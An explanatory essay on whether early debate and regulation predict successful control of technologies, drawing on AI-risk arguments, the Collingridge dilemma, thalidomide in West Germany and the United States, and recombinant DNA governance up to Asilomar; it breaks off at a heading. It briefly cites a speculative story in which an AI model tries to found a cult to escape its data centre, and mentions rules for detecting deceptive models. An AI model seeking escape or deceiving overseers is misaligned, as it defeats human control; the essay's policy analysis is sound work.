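# Does early public debate and regulation of a technology predict that it will be controlled successfully?

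## The claim that early attention is a good sign

The social control of technology means keeping an invention's harms small without giving up most of its benefits. Governments do this through safety standards, bans and conditions on funding, firms do it through design, and scientists sometimes do it by agreeing on which experiments to run. Historians, lawyers and, more recently, people who worry about artificial intelligence have asked when such control succeeds. A common answer is that early attention is a good sign, because if experts, journalists and legislators are already arguing about a technology's hazards before most people have used it, people know about the problem and will probably deal with it.

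The strongest version of this claim is that serious harm is less likely when people take a hazard seriously before a technology is widely used than when they notice it late or never. A plausible reason is that a young industry has few workers and shareholders to defend it, engineers can still change a design cheaply, and researchers have years to find out what the danger is.

The claim combines three different beliefs. The first is that attention causes control, because debate leads to research, rules and changed behaviour that prevent harm. The second, weaker belief is that attention predicts control without necessarily causing it. A country with good scientists and honest officials could have both early debates and good outcomes without the debates causing the outcomes, so starting a debate in a country without such people might achieve nothing. The third is that attention may show only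 that people are worried. People worry about dangerous things, but also about things that are merely new, and if they worry most about what is most dangerous, a loud debate could even be a bad sign.

If early attention causes control, campaigners who raise the alarm early are doing something useful. If it is merely a sign that control is likely, an observer can take some comfort from alarm that arises by itself, but stirring up more of it won't help.

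### Barnett and the "inattentive humanity"

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett clearly stated the hopeful view of AI in late 2023, when he argued against "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the usually unspoken premise that society will miss the risks of AI until too late, or will see them and do little. Barnett found the premise in stories about the coming decades. In one from 2022, somebody uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, another model tries to found a cult to get itself out of its data centre, and the public forgets each episode as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Barnett saw an older scenario behind such stories, in which a small team in a basement builds a machine that goes from obscurity to dominance in weeks or hours. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this scenario in a 2011 debate. If it happened, nobody outside the basement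 would have anything to regulate until it was too late.

Barnett countered this with the events of 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit on it, Congress had held hearings, and prominent scientists had signed a statement that mentioned extinction. All this happened while AI was still "relatively harmless" and its economic effects were tiny. Barnett expected such attention to continue because people think ahead, often take expert advice, and naturally care about not being killed by machines. Capabilities would also grow visibly over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate and study failures. Barnett therefore predicted that governments would adopt broad safety rules as powerful systems spread, "just as we have done for many previous technologies", and put the chance at 60 to 90 per cent that the United States would adopt, before 2035,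 rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

The argument relies heavily on the phrase about previous technologies, but Barnett did not go through the cases. The one old law Barnett did examine, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, is a discouraging example. Congress passed it in 1998 with strong support from both parties, and it made bypassing digital locks illegal even when doing so infringed no copyright. Some critics think it chilled cryptography research around the world and barely reduced piracy. Barnett took the law as a caveat to the whole argument, saying that politicians seldom ignore a safety risk outright but easily write bad rules about things they do not understand. Barnett worried more about hasty rules, which might add a little safety but have serious drawbacks, than about having no rules at all. Barnett also acknowledged that the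 technical problem might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation to solve.

With its caveats, the argument gives decent reason to expect that visible danger will lead to official action, but much weaker reason to expect that this action will bring the technology under control. Early attention was supposed to be reassuring because of that second step.

### The long record of panics

Sceptics regard the same alarm about new machines as a reflex. Feifer (2018) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the track record of technological fear-mongering "is not strong", but granted that current fears might turn out to be justified. The psychologist Amy Orben gives the most careful version of this view in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), which starts with the alarm over radio in the United States. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American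 paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Critics had said much the same about novels in the eighteenth century, and later critics said it about television and social media.

Orben describes a cycle in which a new technology alarms the public, and politicians take up the fear, often to their own advantage, and hand the question to scientists. The scientists have no theory from the last panic to build on, and before they can produce an answer that could guide policy, public attention moves to a newer technology. This is stronger evidence against the belief that attention causes control than any list of silly fears, because the concern is sincere and attracts funding, yet useful policy does not arrive in time even when there is a real harm to prevent. However, the evidence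 comes from research on children and media, where harms are diffuse and hard to measure, so it may not apply to a toxic gas or a reactor.

Public fear also doesn't always match the amount of harm. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years just after the First World War. That war killed roughly the same share of people as the Seven Years' War or the Napoleonic Wars, but industrial killing affected people more deeply. The fear was reasonable, since a worse world war followed within a generation, but its timing owed more to shock than to any new estimate of the danger.

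Other examples that sceptics usually cite are instead about whether opponents can stop a technology. In the early 1470s a Venetian monk, Filippo de Strata, begged the Doge to act against the printing press, and the Doge ignored him. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* pairs this with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s and faced some 12,000 soldiers and a law that made machine-breaking a capital offence. Both the monk and the Luddites lost, but the Luddites were right that the machines threatened their living, and for decades wages lagged while productivity and profits grew. *The doomers were right* (2025) argues that several other warnings people now laugh at were also correct: books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems, and coffee houses did breed revolutionaries. It still considers the benefits to have been worth it.

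The familiar record of "false" alarms mixes groundless fears with fears that came true and that later generations decided they could live with. It probably also includes some successful warnings, since a forecast of disaster that frightens people into fixing the problem looks afterwards like a mistake. Nobody chose the usual examples to be a fair sample, which is why some people have asked for a proper dataset of past technology fears. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, made a more modest claim than either camp when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that many of the people who warned about past technologies were wrong and some, as with nuclear weapons, were right.

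### MIRI looks for precedents

Ten years before Barnett wrote, MIRI had tried to go beyond anecdotes. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, set out an "argument for hope" without endorsing it. The argument was that visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, that leaders who see such signals tend to take safety measures, as they did about asteroids, and that if they take measures, things will go fine. Barnett's argument has nearly the same structure. Muehlhauser doubted every step, because he thought there was more than a one in ten chance that no visible signals would come, that the measures would probably fall short, and that elites often fail to act effectively "despite plenty of warning".

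These were opinions, and MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports an attempt to test them against cases. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability across most kinds of task.) The institute asked Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled earlier dangers, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. Sinick and Muehlhauser settled on six features that would make a past case informative:

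- the threat could become serious at a somewhat unpredictable time;
- the world had very little experience with it;
- a good outcome might need difficult global coordination;
- adequate preparation might take a lot of careful work in advance;
- policy-makers had strong personal incentives to solve the problem;
- failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit everyone.

Most candidates were poor comparisons with AI. The harms of climate change fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have little personal incentive to prevent them. Geomagnetic storms, the solar disturbances that can damage power grids, were too small a risk, even at the top estimate of $30 billion a year. The financial crisis of 2008 was a better match. It hurt a broad range of people, including many in power, and a regulator, Brooksley Born, had warned about excessive borrowing. Senior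 officials ignored the warnings, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick, whose account relied on one book by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called the episode "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI successfully.

The research on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that thin the ozone layer, covered only the first hundred pages of one book. Sinick thought policy-makers might have solved this global problem with "surprising swiftness", but noted that people dispute whether the response was prompt. Recombinant DNA was listed as a case to study later. MIRI declined to draw any confident conclusion from this work.

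That judgment was right, and more cases of the same sort would not have changed it. The six criteria do not include whether anyone raised an early alarm. Sinick and Muehlhauser looked for cases that resembled AGI, so the results could give some indication of how competent leaders are in general, but could not be used to compare technologies that drew early attention with those that did not. The financial crisis does at least rule out the simplest version of the hopeful view, because a well-placed official gave a warning before the harm and many powerful people stood to lose, yet nobody did enough.

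### The Collingridge dilemma

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that earlier is always better, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In his words, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", because a technology's harms depend on how millions of people will use it, and no one has yet seen them do so. By the time the harms are clear, factories, jobs, habits and lobbies have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

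Lead time is the number of years between early attention to a technology and its wide use. A lead time of twenty years gives a society longer to act while acting is still easy. But people know less about a technology twenty years before its wide use than two years before, so they are more likely to focus on the wrong hazard, or on one that does not exist, and a resulting rule may give up real benefits for nothing. We cannot tell from the dilemma alone whether the extra time matters more than the poorer knowledge for a given technology.

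Collingridge looked for ways to keep technology controllable, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. They also show that his dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, all of which they think are open to question. Genus and Stirling (2018) report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his advice to decision-makers included favouring technologies whose errors they can correct cheaply, keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. If he was right, an early debate can be worth having even when its participants wrongly predict the harm, as long as it leaves people able to change course.

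In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson (2016), an environmental lawyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts cases of Collingridge's dilemma by knowledge conditions (whether anyone understands the risk and what would reduce it) and control conditions (whether anyone has the technical means, legal authority and political support to act). Parson argues that history refutes the fatalistic reading of the dilemma, because these conditions vary between kinds of hazard and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Early attention may not be necessary. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone made them cut emissions, and regulation then more or less caught up. Acting late works as long as the delay doesn't cause too much environmental damage.

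Early attention is also not enough when knowledge is poor. Parson cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who found that when nobody is sure how many fish a fleet can safely take, political pressure pushes the estimate towards the high end. Officials can therefore debate the risk of overfishing early and still set the catch limit too high.

Parson describes three kinds of risk that societies have handled fairly well and three that they have had more trouble with. The five technologies that offer the best test of whether early attention is a good sign cover five of these six kinds.

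- Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, and its first risks came from laboratory research, which funders can halt and a small circle of experts can argue through.
- Nuclear power makes electricity by splitting atoms in a small number of large plants, where operators can build in layer upon layer of precaution against rare disasters.
- Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases, long common in refrigerators and spray cans, that destroy ozone by a mechanism nobody knew about when industry took them up.
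- Genetically modified crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, and they belong to a family of techniques so loosely defined that one name covers very different hazards.
- Social media are online services on which users publish to one another, and their harms depend heavily on how people choose to behave there.

The first two belong to the classes of hazard that Parson thinks societies have managed well, and the other three to the difficult classes. Parson argues that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble and delay better than the newness of the technology does. If so, the type of hazard may be a better explanation of a case's outcome than when people began to worry. But Parson drew up the classes already knowing the outcomes, and says that the classes overlap and leave some cases out, so the fit with these five cases doesn't test the classes.

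Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute. Parson concedes that the decision to go ahead with recombinant DNA may have been good judgement or luck. Nuclear power is judged a success because reactors have killed far fewer people than its critics feared, but Parson grants that some of the precaution may have cost too much. Someone who also considers the electricity that reactors never generated could call the same record a failure of control.

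## How to date attention and judge control

Two people who agree on the facts about nuclear power can still disagree about whether society controlled it. They can also disagree about when attention to it began, if one counts from the first worried letter by an expert and the other from the first large protest. A comparison between technologies is of little use unless it uses the same criteria for attention and control in every case.

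*Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2013) tried something similar. Its editors commissioned histories of hazards such as mercury and the pesticide DDT, and gave every author the same seven questions to build a chapter around. The set questions made the chapters easier to compare and let other people check each answer. But they couldn't correct for the choice of cases, which the editors made with a board of advisers, or for the judgments of authors who were close to their subjects.

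### Five dates

Three dates describe when attention arrived, and two more describe what it was early or late for.

- The first qualified warning comes when someone with relevant expertise or first-hand evidence tells people other than the maker that the technology may cause a particular harm.
- The first sustained public controversy begins when newspapers, campaigners or legislators keep returning to the hazard for months.
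- The first binding rule is the first law, regulation or enforceable funding condition aimed at the hazard.
- Wide use begins when the technology becomes an ordinary product or practice in its main market.
- The first accepted evidence of large harm arrives when most specialists agree that the technology has done serious damage.

Warnings get a separate date because experts often know about a danger long before the public does. This date is also the easiest to get wrong, because most new products attract a few worried letters and people later remember the ones that were right. Anyone who knows the outcome can therefore usually find an earlier "first" warning. A partial remedy is to ask whether a sensible reader at the time would have had reason to take the warning more seriously than similar warnings about products that turned out to be harmless.

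Newspaper archives make it easier to date a public controversy, and politicians usually start to feel pressure around the time it begins. But a controversy can start for reasons that have little to do with the hazard. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts, links the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 to rising European opposition to genetically modified organisms. The list rates the cloning as having low relevance to those organisms and causing no harm.

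People who study catastrophic risk have several names for events that raise concern and often use them interchangeably. A warning sign is any event that increases concern about a kind of risk, whether or not it hurts anyone. *Warning shot*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, counts even an exceptionally persuasive book as a warning sign. The page defines a warning shot as an actual global catastrophe that makes humanity's destruction less likely by frightening people about future ones.

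In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses "fire alarm" to mean a warning sign that makes it socially acceptable to act. He took the idea from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that although an alarm bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, people respond to the bell more easily because they don't fear looking foolish. The analogy is imperfect, since people often ignore real fire alarms, but it suggests why years can pass between a good warning and a public controversy.

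A persuasive book can appear before any harm has occurred, but a warning shot is itself a large harm, so attention that begins with a warning shot is early only relative to a larger disaster. Even a huge harm may not lead to much action. Covid-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Its conditions for an effective warning shot include suddenness and a well-formed policy that advocates have ready.

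Binding rules are better evidence of serious intent than speeches, because somebody has to obey them. In 1972 the American public learned that researchers in Alabama had for decades left hundreds of Black men untreated for syphilis. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions that received federal money for research on people to have review boards. That funding condition was enforceable, so it clearly counts as evidence of serious intent. A law that nobody applies to the hazard in question is only symbolic, and counting it would make it seem that a negligent government had acted promptly.

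Wide use has no natural threshold, so a scorer has to choose one before looking at the outcome and should say how much a different choice would change the result. The date when a harm is accepted depends partly on how hard people look for it. A country with good medical records may recognise an injury years before a country with poor ones, even if the same number of people have been hurt in both.

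### Two clocks

Lead time is a subtraction, and it has two versions:

lead time before wide use = date of wide use − date of attention

lead time before harm = date of accepted large harm − date of attention

A positive lead time means that attention came first. With three possible dates of attention, a case can have six lead times, so "people worried about it twenty years early" means little unless the speaker specifies which one.

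The time from attention to wide use is the relevant measure for the Collingridge dilemma, because it shows how long people had before the technology became hard to change. The time from attention to accepted harm shows how long they had before the damage was undeniable. The two measures always differ by the time between wide use and accepted harm, whatever date of attention the scorer uses. Attention that arrives between those two points is late by the first measure and early by the second. CFCs are an example, because they were already in wide use when chemists warned about them but had not yet produced a visible ozone hole.

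Some cases have no date of large harm or no date of wide use. A country may control a technology so well that it never causes large harm, or a ban may keep it from ever being widely used. Dropping these cases would exclude some of the best successes, so it is better to record that attention came first and leave the interval blank.

### Three verdicts

Each case also needs three separate judgments about how it turned out. The hazard outcome is how much of the feared or actual harm occurred. The benefit outcome is how much of the technology's useful application remained after the response. Attribution is whether the rules caused a good outcome or the hazard was small anyway.

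The absence of harm doesn't by itself show that a technology was controlled successfully. The rules may have worked, but the warning may also have been a false alarm, few people may have used the technology, or the injuries may take another twenty years to appear. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a successful rule removes the exposure that would have shown whether the danger was real. The European Environment Agency found that false positives, cases where governments regulated something that turned out to be safe, were "few and far between" compared with warnings that nobody acted on. That may well be true, but a false positive is hard to prove once people have stopped using the product.

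Because of the benefit outcome, a scorer can't count every ban as a success. A government could eliminate road deaths by banning cars, but few people would call that control. How much benefit is lost in a ban depends largely on the alternatives. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) describes a hormone drug that doctors gave women to test for pregnancy, and that some researchers suspected of causing birth defects. In 1978 a commission of German hormone specialists concluded that the harm was unproven, but that simple laboratory tests had made the drug unnecessary for this purpose. Banning that use would therefore have lost very little benefit, even if the suspicion was wrong.

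Attribution is usually the weakest of the three verdicts, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the rules. The best evidence comes from comparing places that faced the same hazard but handled it differently. The sleeping pill thalidomide is an unusually useful case because it allows this comparison.

### Thalidomide in West Germany

Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 under the name Contergan. Customers could buy it without a prescription, and, according to the broadcaster DW, advertisements called it as harmless as a sugar cookie. *Contergan* (Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, 2017) reports that about five million West Germans took it. The company put the number of daily users at 350,000 at the end of 1959 and about a million two years later. It was the country's most popular sleeping pill from the spring of 1960, so spring 1960 is a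 reasonable date for wide use.

The first warning is much harder to date. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that in 1956 a Grünenthal employee gave samples of the drug to his pregnant wife, whose daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day. A single unexplained malformation gave little reason to suspect a sleeping pill. According to an Associated Press timeline (2012), a gynaecologist told the company in 1959 that the drug led to deformities in babies. That warning was specific and correct, but it went to the manufacturer. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm write that doctors and pharmacists who noticed damage usually told only the maker, which could then delay the news. It is therefore better to date attention from the first warning that reaches someone outside the company, and to record the 1959 message as evidence against the company.

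The first printed warning about thalidomide concerned nerve damage rather than birth defects. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* published a letter from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, about patients who had taken the drug for eight months to two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* lists their complaints as tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities and cramps at night. West German papers on nerve damage followed in May 1961, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* covered the problem in August without starting a wider debate.

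In November 1961, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and a doctor named McBride in Australia independently identified thalidomide as the cause of birth defects. A Sunday newspaper reported the suspicion on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug the next day. For some months the press mostly joined doctors and officials in trying to calm the public. The full scandal began only in the spring of 1962, when newspapers focused on the injured children.

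Specialists broadly accepted the link in early 1962. By these dates, Florence's warning came about eight months after wide use began but a year before specialists accepted the harm. The warning about birth defects came a year and a half after wide use began and only a few months before that acceptance. If the gynaecologist's message to the company counted, however, the first warning would have come before wide use, so one questionable choice about a single letter can turn a late warning into an early one.

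The date of the first binding rule is just as easy to misread. West Germany's first drug law dates from 1961 and was in force when the scandal broke, and many experts initially thought highly of it. But while officials waited for it during the 1950s, companies could put drugs on the market without effective checks. The coming law did speed up a prescription requirement for thalidomide, which was a response to nerve damage. Once the birth defects became known, officials' inexperience with the new law delayed a ban. The prescription requirement therefore counts as a rule about nerve damage. It would be wrong to credit the government with a rule against birth defects, because having a drug law did not mean that people were protected from them.

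The hazard outcome was terrible. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found that the malformations affected 0.17 per cent of newborns in Hamburg, while other malformations had not become more common. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn put the West German total at about 5,000 children and the world total at 10,000 or more, whereas Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm treat 10,000 as the upper end of serious estimates. Doctors had no duty to report cases and could easily miss damage to internal organs. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, adds that many more pregnancies probably ended in miscarriage or stillbirth, so nobody will know the true number.

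The withdrawal of thalidomide in West Germany worked, since the wave of malformations ended after the drug left the market. Patients also lost relatively little, although thalidomide had one real advantage over the older barbiturate sleeping pills, since an overdose was much less likely to kill. But the withdrawal came far too late for the case to count as control.

### The reviewer who kept asking

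In the United States, a company could not sell a new drug until it had given the government evidence that the drug was safe. The William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill, in September 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration a month earlier. In an interview about her career, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors gave the application to a newcomer because sleeping pills seemed easy to review. If a reviewer raised no objection within sixty days, the drug was automatically approved.

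A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey all found gaps in the application. It contained reports from about thirty doctors, but many of the reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Kelsey stopped the automatic approval by telling the company that the application was incomplete, and she did the same when the company sent more material. In early 1961 she came across Florence's letter, which had arrived late, probably because of a postal strike. The nerve damage it reported seemed a strange effect for a simple sleeping pill, so she asked for more proof of safety.

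She then asked what the drug might do during pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that babies could not process some drugs as adults could, and Kelsey had earlier worked on quinine and embryos. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, nine months of exposure might injure a fetus. She did not foresee missing limbs, and later said that the objections rested "on theoretical grounds". Florence had warned about nerve damage rather than birth defects, but the warning led Kelsey to ask about harm to the fetus.

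The company pressed for approval in time for Christmas, when it expected its best sales, and offered to add warnings about pregnancy and nerve damage to the label. It had still not satisfied the FDA when news of the birth defects arrived from Germany on 30 November 1961, and it withdrew the application on 8 March 1962. There had been no public debate about thalidomide in America by then. According to *Saving Marilyn*, an article by MDDUS, a British defence organisation for doctors, the press frenzy began four months after the withdrawal, with a front-page story in the *Washington Post* that supporters of stricter drug laws had helped to arrange. Congress had been arguing over such a law for five or six years, and then passed one almost at once.

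| | West Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First qualified warning | December 1960 for nerve damage, November 1961 for birth defects | Same warnings; reviewer asks about pregnancy in 1961 |
| Sustained public controversy | Spring 1962 | July 1962 |
| First binding rule | Prescription requirement, 1961 | Proof of safety before sale, already in force |
| Wide use | Spring 1960 | Never |
| Accepted evidence of large harm | Early 1962 | Early 1962, from abroad |
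| Hazard outcome | About 5,000 children | About 17 known births |
| Benefit outcome | Little lost | Little lost |
| Attribution | Withdrawal ended the harm, too late | Review prevented most of it, with some luck |

The American hazard outcome was good but not perfect. The rule on sales did not cover samples, and Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for testing, and told some of them not to bother much with records. The FDA found about seventeen children with thalidomide injuries, though Kelsey did not claim that the count was complete. Roughly half of the children's mothers had obtained the drug abroad. After the new law, companies had to show why they thought a drug was safe before they tested it on people, and doctors had to obtain patients' consent.

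The outcome is easier to attribute to regulation here than in most cases. The hazard was certainly real, because the same pill injured thousands of children elsewhere, and the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits Kelsey with saving perhaps thousands of people. Luck still played a part. Merrell had apparently put little effort into the application because it expected no trouble, and a better one might have passed before anyone asked about pregnancy. Kelsey also didn't have to prove that the drug was dangerous. She only had to delay approval for fifteen months, during which injuries in other countries proved it. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm warn that comparisons between the two countries tend to exaggerate the role of regulation and leave out chance, and note that thalidomide never reached the market in France or the Eastern bloc either.

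The two cases suggest that a technology can be controlled without public controversy, which came too late to matter in either country. They also give some support to the idea that early rules help, but the useful American rule covered new drugs in general, and Congress had passed it for reasons unrelated to thalidomide.

Assuming that one country's record holds worldwide can lead to scientific errors as well as wrong scores. According to Kelsey, a German researcher named Weicker suspected that thalidomide caused malformations and asked American medical centres whether they had seen similar cases. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. Weicker had been led to believe that the drug was on sale across the United States, so the lack of cases elsewhere seemed to suggest that it was safe. National rules can also differ for years after a scandal. Sweden banned hormone pregnancy tests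 in 1972, the United States in 1975 and Britain in 1978, but the manufacturer kept selling its product in West Germany until 1981. A scorer who looked only at Sweden would miss nine years of use in the country where the test originated.

### Outcomes that change later

A verdict should include a date because some harms take decades to appear. In the 1950s doctors generally regarded the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) as safe to give to pregnant women. In the 1970s it became notorious because it could cause cancer in people exposed to it before birth. Anyone who scored the drug in 1960 would have recorded a good hazard outcome. Short-lived injuries are best scored early, but slow ones should be scored only after at least the suspected delay between exposure and disease has passed. Until then, the entry should be "unknown".

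Benefits can appear late too. In 1962, a permanent worldwide ban on thalidomide would have seemed to deprive people only of another sleeping pill. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* recounts that in 1965 a doctor named Sheskin reported that the drug worked against a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors now also use it against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. Under strict schemes, they check that patients are not pregnant during treatment. These schemes preserve much of the benefit while keeping the danger small, which is closer to control than the original withdrawal was. But they don't work equally well everywhere. In Brazil, Vargesson reports, some leprosy patients shared their pills with people who did not know the risk, and children were again born with thalidomide injuries.

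## Recombinant DNA research

In the 1970s, a group of molecular biologists paused their own recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had fallen ill and before most people had heard of the technique. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that people still routinely cite this episode as the best example of scientists governing risky research well.

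The technique joins DNA from different cells. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main chromosome. Researchers take plasmids out of a bacterium and cut them open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. They then cut up DNA from another cell, which can come from a fly, a frog or a person. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends that attach to any other end cut in the same way, so when researchers mix the two, some of the plasmids close up again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. Researchers put these plasmids back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece every time they divide. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the foreign piece is usually one gene or less in a cell that already has thousands, so the result isn't half bacterium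 and half frog.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and that had contaminated some early polio vaccine. His laboratory planned to join SV40's DNA to bacterial genes and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. If bacteria carrying its genes escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might multiply and spread those genes from person to person.

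Nobody knew how likely this was. Berg was indignant at first, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the *E. coli* step. He also helped organise a January 1973 meeting on tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The participants found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in humans, and the several million people who had received contaminated polio vaccine showed no sign of extra cancers. This was reassuring about SV40 itself but was little help in judging the risk of putting its genes into a gut bacterium.

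The question became urgent because the technique suddenly became easy. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids using a single enzyme and grown the result in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The discussion lasted about half an hour on the last morning, and the attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to recommend "specific actions or guidelines". They made the letter public, and *Science* printed it that September.

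The Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They also asked colleagues to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. Finally, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The moratorium had no legal force, but everyone appears to have observed it, according to Grace's study for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015).

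### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, returned to Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. The most detailed account is by Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year and so was not a neutral observer. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) describes a circular problem, in which the experiments needed to measure the risks included the ones the scientists had stopped doing.

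Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, proposed what became known as biological containment. Researchers could use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous. One group worked through the night and by morning had designed a safer virus for carrying genes. The following evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might have to pay if an experiment injured somebody, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over the work. This alarmed the scientists at least as much as the talk of epidemics had, and made them determined to agree on safety rules before someone else imposed them.

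The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a vote on the last morning. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Watson, who had turned against the moratorium he had signed, and Cohen, who objected to approving a text before seeing the wording. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with a level of containment. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs. They gave "ignorance" as the reason for caution, said that precautions should be strictest at the beginning, and acknowledged that many hazards might prove smaller than they feared. They expected to be wrong and made the rules easy to change, which was close to what Collingridge later advised.

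### The NIH rules and the fight in Cambridge

The NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Fredrickson announced the full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
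- P3 required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory, so that germs would not drift out.
- P4 required airtight cabinets, which scientists could reach into only through built-in gloves.

There were also three levels of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, meant using K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken the strain further, for example so that it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature or died in sunlight, and they had to give NIH data on how well it survived. Every permitted type of experiment required a minimum level of each kind of containment.

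Institutions had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules. Private companies were free to ignore them, but many followed them voluntarily. In 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, including one that proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. None of the bills reached the floor of either house.

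The public argument was loudest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream", and held a packed hearing on the same day that Fredrickson announced the guidelines. The city council then suspended P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the question. The suspension lasted three months according to Distillations and six according to Talbot.

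The board included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions, including a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council enacted these recommendations in February 1977.

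Issues in Science and Technology argues from this episode that the scientists' self-regulation was only a small part of how society controlled the technology. That seems about half right, because the residents accepted the scientists' technical rules almost unchanged, but gave them legal force and publicly asked questions that few people had been able to ask at Asilomar. The residents' involvement did the industry little harm, as so many biotechnology firms later set up in Cambridge that people nicknamed it "Genetown".

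### Why NIH relaxed the rules

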